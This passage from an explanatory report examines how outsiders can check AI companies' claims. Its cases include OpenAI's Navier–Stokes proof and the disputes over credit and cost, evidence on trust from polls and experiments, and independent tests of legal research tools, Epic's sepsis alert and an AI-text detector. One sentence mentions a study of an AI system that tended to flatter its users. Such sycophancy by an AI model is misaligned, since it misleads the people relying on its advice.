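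Miller thought the failure to credit others was deliberate and pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio said more mildly that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. Anyone can check for a missing citation by comparing the two papers, but this doesn't show why it is missing. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognising it. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, which the critics had not complained about, and that it would make small updates to the paper.

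OpenAI also said the ten results cost a total of $2,000 in tokens, or an average of $200 each. Tokens are the small units of text that companies use to set prices for using a model. The figure excludes the cost of training the model and paying the people who worked on the results. To judge how cheap the mathematics was, an outsider would also need to know whether the $2,000 includes the cost of problems that Astra failed to solve.

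### The Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The equations are

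∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law, and the second means that the fluid does not compress.

The Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A is that a fluid in infinite space with no outside force always stays smooth. Statement B is the same claim for a fluid whose motion repeats in space. Statement C is that, for some smooth starting state and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. Statement D is the periodic version of C. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

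OpenAI's agents found a vortex that blows up under a smooth force as it spirals inward and stretches long and thin. It is easy to write down a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. For this vortex, the terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Because OpenAI published the formal proof, anyone can run Lean on it instead of taking the company's word for the mathematics, as TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, people still have to check whether the statement in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians wanted to prove. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told the magazine he was "thrilled that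 the problem was solved".

Statement A remained open after OpenAI's proof. A and C can both be true, because a fluid might blow up when something stirs it in exactly the right way but never blow up when left alone. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without the force. Many experts found the solution unsatisfying for this reason, according to *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* (Shaw, 2026). The proof is correct, and their complaint is about how interesting the theorem is or how the Institute worded the problem.

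OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize is weak evidence that the company doubted whether its result qualified. TNW, a technology news site, read the decision that way, but the official problem explicitly allows a force in C and D, as *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains. The Institute still listed the problem as unsolved in mid-September, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it will consider a solution.

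On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, posted a further AI-assisted proof to close the loophole about the force. Shaw reports that they rushed out an unpolished version without the Lean certificate, which was to follow soon. Until they release the certificate, other mathematicians have to check the proof by reading it.

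### How much did people help?

Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried because of events in September. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they had published several related results, including a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (ν = 0). That singularity also needed a smooth force. The two sides have since disagreed about how OpenAI reached its proof.

Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told Alpöge in a message that an internal model produced the proof "with very little human input". In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Buckmaster says that this description turned out to be untrue and that a whole team had been working on the problem. Bubeck says in the same article that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics.

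OpenAI's own write-up gives some support to both. Staff assigned separate groups of agents to prove and disprove smoothness. When nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

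The agents probably did nearly all of the mathematics, while people did a good deal of managing. Whether that counts as "very little human input" depends on what counts as input. Rabanser and colleagues found the same gap in Google's claim about its operating system. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the paper as acknowledging that mathematicians and AI models worked together. A record of every prompt would be more informative than either description. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, and TNW lists the agents' logs among the things that would help settle the dispute.

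### What did it cost, and what else did OpenAI try?

The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Buckmaster called the amount of computing power insane, and OpenAI doesn't dispute that it was large. Bubeck told *Quanta Magazine* that the computing power had cost several million dollars.

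An outsider can roughly check that figure. OpenAI reports 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it tried, which Willison calculates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of them, so its share is

$15 million × 130/300 = $6.5 million

This is consistent with Bubeck's estimate, though the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. It is more than 30,000 times the $200 that OpenAI reported for an average Astra result. The claims "AI can now do research mathematics cheaply" and "AI can now solve a Millennium problem" therefore refer to very different budgets.

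The remaining 170 billion tokens went to the other problems, including Euler. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had the model try all six open Millennium problems, and quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the wider effort. But one in six is not a meaningful success rate, because OpenAI took agents off the other five problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

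### Where did the ideas come from?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof for Euler by 22 August. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August and launched the effort on 1 September. Both sides agree that the effort began after OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI finished its proof on 5 September.

Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had learned more than a rumour. He knew of almost nobody else who was approaching the Millennium problem through a smooth force, and he did not think a model would choose that route within days from the problem statement alone. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, but its Euler proof did not. OpenAI says its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before the pair published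 it.

The similarity could have an innocent explanation. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Madrid. According to *Quanta Magazine*, the two men combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into one that blows up. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth. The remaining task was to make it smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and staff had suggested all four official statements to them, including the two that allow a force. Two teams completing the same published programme would probably produce similar proofs even if neither had seen the other's work.

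This leaves open whether OpenAI's models had learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work during training. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," and Live Science reports that he called the allegations "false and inflammatory". But his denial covers only what OpenAI gave its model during the effort. OpenAI thought it unlikely that its models had benefited from the pair's work in Codex, with identifying details removed, but could not rule it out.

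Whether OpenAI could have trained on the drafts depends partly on which kind of account the pair used. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal accounts have to opt out. The dates allow it, since the pair had been working for most of a year before the training run began, but there is no evidence that it happened. Buckmaster said in September that he did not know and was accusing nobody, although Shaw reports that he has since said he suspects OpenAI took his data. Checking the proof in Lean can't show whether the drafts were used, because a proof built on someone's private drafts would pass just as an original one would. Outsiders would need evidence about the model's training data, which OpenAI holds.

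The two sides also dispute what they said in private. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off his own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over the accusations, a remark Buckmaster describes as a threat. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Bubeck. TNW verified neither account.

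### What mathematicians ask of companies

A proof can be correct and still teach people very little. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", though it passed Lean's check. He apologised for publishing what he considered an "AI slop" write-up of the Euler result.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, says it reflects growing alarm about the technology industry. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Gowers (2026), another medallist, publicly declined to sign it in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields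 medallists’ letter*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he expected the objections to become less convincing over time. He argued that people already accept proofs too long for any one mathematician to absorb, and that groups of mathematicians can work out what an AI-written proof means, as they do with human ones.

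The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) made the most detailed demands, before the Astra and Navier–Stokes announcements. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks authors to disclose the tools and computing resources they used, to actively try to find and credit the sources of a result, and to say so when they can't. It says people must remain responsible for both the proofs and the citations. It asks mathematical organisations to insist on peer-reviewed publication, with press releases and blog posts only as support. It suggests they might also require formal verification, a human-written explanation of the main argument, or outside review before submission. It asks companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet at least the standards mathematicians expect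 of one another, and to let their staff speak openly about company policies.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release met several of these demands. The company disclosed the number of agents, hours and tokens, and the paper cited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But OpenAI announced the result on a press call before outsiders could see the proof. Outsiders also can't repeat the search, because the model is not public, which the European Mathematical Society called a major problem for open science.

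The Lean check took less than a day, which is faster than peer review, and the kernel is more reliable than a referee for checking correctness. But a referee may know of earlier work, such as a paper from 2016, that shows a result isn't new. OpenAI could get much of that benefit without waiting for a journal by sending a result to a few specialists before announcing that it is new. In the Astra case, specialists recognised the earlier work within days of the announcement.

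### Which Navier–Stokes claims did anyone check?

| Claim | Evidence | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: the formal theorem follows from Lean's rules | Public Lean files | Lean's kernel, and anyone who reruns it |
| Faithful statement: the formal theorem is the official problem | The Lean statement and the Institute's text, both public | People have to compare them; Fefferman, who wrote the official text, speaks of the problem as solved |
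| Novelty: nobody had proved it before | The earlier literature | Outside mathematicians, who welcomed it as new and identified the strategy it built on |
| Autonomy: the model needed very little human input | OpenAI's description of what its staff did | No independent check; Buckmaster disputes it |
| Cost: several million dollars | Bubeck's estimate and OpenAI's token counts | Consistent with Willison's prices, but nobody outside has audited the token counts |
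| Failures: OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems | OpenAI's account | No independent check |
| Origin of ideas: published work | Citations and the similarity of the methods | Outside mathematicians, including the European Mathematical Society |
| Origin of ideas: no use of the pair's private drafts | OpenAI's denial that it accessed them, and its concession about training | No independent check |

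## Do unverified claims reduce trust?

Haydn Belfield spoke of a crisis of trust when he announced the 2020 report on verifiable claims, but he didn't measure it. Pollsters have since found that most Americans have little trust in AI companies. Showing that unchecked claims are the cause is much harder. In theory, such claims should somewhat reduce trust in a company, mostly when somebody exposes a false one. The surveys point at least as strongly to other causes, and the few relevant experiments give mixed results. There is a better case that unverified claims lead people to trust bad products too much and good ones too little.

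### What an announcement is worth

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a company's model has some new ability. A company whose model has the ability announces it 95% of the time, and a company whose model lacks it announces it anyway 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(ability | announcement) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 32%

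So the ability is still more likely to be absent than present. Now suppose that outsiders see a test result instead of an announcement. The test detects a real ability 95% of the time and reports one that isn't there 5% of the time:

P(ability | positive test) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

Companies with a real ability announce it exactly as often as they test positive for it. An announcement is weaker evidence than a positive test only because companies without the ability so often announce it too.

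The announcement doesn't lower belief in the ability in either calculation. It is evidence for the ability, if only slight, as long as companies with the ability are more likely to make such an announcement than companies without it. Silence lowers that belief from 20% to about 2%. If unverified claims reduce trust, they must do so by changing what people think of the company.

Suppose half of all companies are careful and the other half are boastful. When a careful company lacks an ability, it claims to have it only 5% of the time, while a boastful company does so 50% of the time. Outsiders can't tell which kind they are dealing with.

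| What outsiders know | Chance that the company is boastful | Chance that the ability is real |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% |
| The company announced the ability | 72% | 46% |
| A conclusive check then confirmed it | 50% | 100% |
| A conclusive check then refuted it | 91% | 0% |

The announcement raises belief in the ability but lowers trust in the company, because boastful companies announce more often. Confirming the claim only removes this added suspicion. Refuting it does lasting damage to trust, since the company's next announcement, about a different ability, would raise belief in that ability from 20% to 34%, instead of 46%.

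This supports a limited version of the view that unverified claims reduce trust. A company loses some trust when it makes an unchecked claim, even a true one, but it loses the most when a claim fails a check. If many current claims are false, more checking would and should lower trust at first.

### Why honest companies struggle to stand out

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener who wants similar things to the speaker, but that it conveys less as their interests diverge. An AI company wants customers to think well of its model whether or not the model is good. If companies without an ability announced it as often as companies with it, 95% of the time, an announcement would leave a listener's belief that the company has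 the ability at 20%. The 50% in the example therefore assumes that something restrains companies without the ability, such as the risk of a lawsuit or of an employee talking to a journalist.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons" (bad used cars) explains why this hurts honest sellers. Suppose half of the AI tools for some job save a customer $100,000 a year and the other half save $20,000. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good tool costs $70,000 a year to provide, even an honest maker leaves the market, and customers who realise this will pay only $20,000 for the tools that remain. Telling customers that the tool is good doesn't help, because makers of bad tools say the same. An inspection that customers believed would keep the good tool on the market if the inspection cost less than $30,000 a year.

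Akerlof's argument applies better to AI claims that customers can't check for themselves, such as a promise to delete documents or to test for dangerous abilities. It applies less well to claims about how good a chatbot is, because a customer can try one for a month before spending much.

If sellers can prove their quality for free, buyers should be able to work out the quality of every seller, even those that stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five companies' models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test. Each company can publish its score or say nothing, but can't lie. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model is average, at 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 publish. The three silent companies now average 30, so the one with 50 publishes, and then the one with 30 does too. Customers can work out that the last silent company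 has the worst model.

AI companies don't disclose everything, so some of the assumptions must be false. Disclosure can hurt a company when a log would help attackers or competitors. Some claims can't be checked even if the company is willing. Customers don't agree on a single scale, so companies can choose which benchmark to be judged on. Another assumption is that customers know when a company has a result to hide, but outsiders learned that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena only because researchers went looking for them.

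The argument also requires customers to treat a company's silence as bad news, and some evidence suggests that they don't. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some carried a traffic-light label for how well they met the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Participants trusted products with a green label most and those with a red label least. They rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow label, although they had just learned how the labels worked. A company whose product would get a red label would therefore be trusted more if it left the label off.

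That may be a sensible reaction if most products haven't been assessed yet, and Pfeuffer notes that certification is usually optional. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, with or without a label. But the slogans, such as "Listens. Thinks things through.", were much vaguer than a claim to have beaten a rival on a benchmark.

### What surveys can show

Pollsters ask about trust in AI in several ways. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) has a question about US companies that develop and use AI, while Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has one about businesses in general, most of which only buy AI. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) covers trust in the technology and in individual brands. Anthropic (2026) paid for a much larger survey on whom people trusted to make decisions about AI.

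| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% "not too much" or "none", the same as in August 2024 |
| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but above 2023 and 2024 |
| Laughlin | 1,048 US adults, May 2026 | How much people trust AI in general | 36% "not at all", up from 27% in August 2025 |
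| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15%, against 43% for independent experts |

Trust in AI companies is clearly low in the United States, but whether it is falling is less clear. Pew found no change in a year and a half. Morning Consult tracks net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026.

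None of these questions measures whether people believe what AI companies announce. The closest evidence is a list of statements in Laughlin's report, where only 13% of Americans agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limits and risks of their products, and 33% agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. Agreement was low across the list. Even the most popular positive statement, that AI companies make information easier to find, got 31%. The 13% figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 87% think the companies are hiding something.

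*Below the Surface* (2026) argues that repeated, unfulfilled promises of imminent revolutions wear down public trust in science as a whole. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect, and it attributes much of the loss of trust in science to political polarisation.

Politics also affects trust in AI companies. According to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, although both groups had heard the same claims from the company. Laughlin links the fall in trust since October 2025 to news of layoffs, deepfakes, and mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. The only evidence for this link is timing, but there would be no better evidence for attributing the fall to the exposure of exaggerated claims.

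Differences between countries are also hard to explain by overclaiming alone. In the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell in the United States, Canada and Australia but rose by 8 to 11 points in Brazil, India and Indonesia, even though OpenAI's announcements reached all six countries. About three-quarters of Americans don't know or have no opinion of Anthropic or xAI, so most probably don't follow disputes about benchmarks. Even if the English-language press exposes more of the exaggerations, that may not explain the difference.

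### Experiments on false claims

An experiment can separate the effect of a false claim from everything else in the news. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from an invented company that said it did, or did not, use AI. The customers then fell ill, got less money than they expected, and learned whether the company had used AI to calculate their cover. These are their average ratings of the company, from 1 (worst) to 7:

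| | It used AI | It did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It said it used AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (false boast) |
| It said it did not | 2.12 (false denial) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared each lie with the honest version of the same statement. The false denial lowered the company's score by 1.27 points, while the false boast lowered it by only 0.05, a difference that could easily be chance. They suggest that people have come to expect companies to boast about AI, so they don't feel betrayed by a false boast.

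However, this comparison mixes the effect of lying with the effect of using AI. The boastful insurer lied, but the honest insurer let AI decide how much a sick customer would get. If people dislike both, the effects could cancel out. Suppose that claiming to use AI, using it, and lying each change the rating by a fixed amount. The four averages then imply that using AI lowers the rating by 0.61 points and lying lowers it by 0.66, which would explain the 0.05 difference the experiment found. This calculation assumes that both lies are equally damaging, which can't be tested with these data. But it shows that the experiment is weak evidence that boasting is harmless. The experiment also concerned whether a company used AI at all, not how capable the AI was.

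### Experiments on certificates

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that research in several industries consistently finds audited company claims more credible than self-reported ones. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification can show outsiders that a company is trustworthy, which its internal controls can't do. Experiments on certificates for AI products have had less consistent results.

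The most favourable result comes from Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They asked 302 people in Switzerland to rate their trust in AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and music recommendations, then to rate it again after learning that the AI had earned a label from an independent audit. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. But no control group gave a second rating without the label, and participants could probably guess what the researchers expected.

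*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) used separate groups and found no such effect. The 520 participants imagined investing an inheritance of €100,000 through an automated or a human adviser. One group read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified the automated adviser. Another read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly, and a third got no assurance.

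| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| No assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| Formally proven | 3.04 | €56,020 |

The differences in both columns are small enough to be chance. Participants' trust changed substantially when they then learned that their investment had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. One investment is poor evidence of an adviser's quality, because much depends on the market. Still, participants were reasonable not to treat the proof as a promise of profit, since proving that an adviser respects its customers' appetite for risk doesn't show that it picks good shares.

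Who issues the certificate seems to matter. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the issuer. This fits the argument in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that audits can add to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. An invented seal in an online experiment has no such consequences. These studies also tested ordinary consumers, and a regulator or corporate buyer who can read the audit report may respond quite differently.

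### Growing use and misplaced trust

Low trust does not appear to be a serious commercial problem for AI companies, because more people are using AI. According to Pew, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Pew changed its question from whether people had ever used one to whether they ever do, which if anything understates the rise. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. Many people use AI even though they distrust it. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% of Americans had used AI, while 58% trusted it little or not at all.

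Distrust may still have slowed this growth. Pew found that 45% of Americans who don't use chatbots said a major reason was not trusting the chatbots to give accurate information, and 54% cited concern about their personal information. Better evidence about accuracy and privacy might win some of them over, though 60% said they weren't interested.

Investors may also reward bold claims. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla cite an estimate that start-ups that mention AI attract 15% to 50% more investment than those that don't. Part of that gap may exist because start-ups that really use AI are better investments, but a founder who sees the figure still has a reason to mention AI.

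People can also believe in a technology without trusting the companies that sell it. In Anthropic's survey, 75% of Americans said AI could do research at least as well as people, five times the share who trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Low trust in companies therefore doesn't protect people from relying too much on their products.

Warnings don't seem to offer much protection either. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study, people rated their trust in paragraphs of advice that came with various disclaimers. The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, and people generally found the advice credible whichever disclaimer they saw. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested 2,610 people with an AI system that tended to flatter its users. The stronger warnings slightly reduced people's stated trust in the system, by less than a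 fifth of a standard deviation, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Surveys of trust in AI may therefore reveal little about how much people rely on it.

Trust can be misplaced even when its average level is right. Suppose one product in five works, and customers give every product a 20% chance of working. They are right on average, but they trust the good product far too little and the four bad ones too much. If all five makers then announce that their product works, a poll would show the same level of trust as before, but not the harm to customers who pick a bad product. Pfeuffer's participants made a similar mistake when they gave every unlabelled product a middling rating.

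### Dismissing true claims

People who have seen too much hype can become too skeptical. In September 2026 Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about their safety concerns. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports his argument that AI has plateaued and that talk of doom props up the companies' valuations before they go public. Sharka's evidence was his own experience of building AI systems, and he sells a competing product.

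OpenAI and Anthropic replied that their fears came from private tests and from models Sharka had never seen. Outsiders couldn't check that, so they had little basis for judging whether the fears were sincere. But they could check that AI had not plateaued, because OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof 20 days before the article appeared, and anyone could run it through Lean.

Excessive suspicion can also keep good evidence from convincing people. Someone who initially gives a company's claim a 2% chance of being true, instead of 20%, will reach only 28% after the positive test in the first example, instead of 83%. Starting at 2% is reasonable for a rare ability, but not if it is based only on the company's past exaggeration. That history is a good reason to discount the company's next announcement, but it doesn't affect the error rate of a test that somebody else designed and ran.

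OpenAI's record with Erdős problems shows the harm that confusion can do. In October 2025 the company had to withdraw its claim that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Seven months later, its model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Readers who remembered the withdrawn claim had good reason to wait for mathematicians to check the new result, but no reason to keep doubting it after the check. Many sceptics likewise suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos model, which outside testers were later able to examine.

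## How can users tell whether a product works as advertised?

Buyers most need to know how often a product fails on work like their own. An advertised accuracy figure rarely shows this, because the vendor usually chose the test cases and decided what counted as an error. Buyers therefore also need to know the test conditions, including whether people corrected the output before anyone scored it. Vendors can replace the model behind a product overnight, so buyers need notice when the model changes.

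Outsiders have compared a few AI products with their advertising. They usually found the product worse than promised, but in one important case they later confirmed the vendor's figure.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate the American market for legal research. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its AI tool, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Both companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model can then draw on those documents instead of relying only on its training. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong documents or the model misinterprets the right ones.

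Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these tools on 202 legal questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't later drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation; 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts; 22 contained a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts. The researchers called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or cited nothing for its main points.

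| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The ranking changes in the last column, which is calculated from the others. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, but only because it gave so few complete answers. Nearly half of the complete answers it gave were wrong.

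Some of the gap between promise and performance comes from how "hallucination" is defined. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The citation linked to a real document, so it was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense, but it was useless. This kind of mistake may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice it.

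A law firm shouldn't expect exactly these error rates. Magesh and colleagues wrote some of the questions to probe known weaknesses, and a firm's own questions may be easier. Grading also involves judgement, and a fourth person who rechecked 48 answers agreed with the original grade on 85% of them. The test dates from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. A lawyer in December 2026 can't use the study to choose a tool, but its definitions are still a good basis for a new test.

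Getting access was also a problem. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to test Westlaw's tool, and agreed only after they had published their first results without it.

### A hospital alarm, in 2021 and now

Epic Systems sells software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. Its sepsis model scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the first version had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

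In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of only 0.63. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports that the model raised an alert on 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, nevertheless said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains his reasoning. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. A model that recognises sepsis once the doctor has started treating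 it can do well on Epic's test without giving the doctor any new information.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. Epic gave the researchers its own figure, 0.83 to 0.86, in a video meeting. Epic's claim therefore held up, and the 2021 study is not a good reason to dismiss the current version. The older criticism still matters to some hospitals, because more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, and it did worse than its replacement at all four sites.

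A good AUC doesn't tell a nurse how many alerts will be false. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model correctly stayed silent for 96% of those who didn't. By Bayes' rule,

P(sepsis | alert) = (0.60 × 0.018) / (0.60 × 0.018 + 0.04 × 0.982) ≈ 22%

which is close to the 20% that the researchers measured. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four sites, yet four alerts in five were false, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

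The false-alarm rate also depends on which alerts count as correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise different rates for the same product. If sepsis must follow within 12 hours, staff have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. If it can follow at any time during the hospital stay, they have to check four to eight.

Hospitals can't copy one another's settings either. The cutoff score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts save lives.

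### An AI detector that was "98 percent" accurate

Workado sold a program for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, said in 2025 that independent testing had found the program 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. It alleged that the underlying model was effective only on academic writing. The 98% figure could therefore have been right for academic texts, but Workado had claimed it for "all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025).

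The difference between 98% and 53% accuracy is larger in practice than it looks. Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, ten of them written by AI, with a detector that is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98% accuracy, it flags about ten AI-written essays and two human ones. At 53%, it flags about five AI-written essays and 42 human ones, so nearly nine in ten of the students whose essays it flags are innocent. Even the 98% detector wrongly flags two students' essays, which is a good reason to ask any vendor how often its detector flags human writing, separately from its overall accuracy.

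The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the 53% figure. The figure also doesn't show how well other companies' detectors or the newest ones work.

### How an accuracy figure changes what people do

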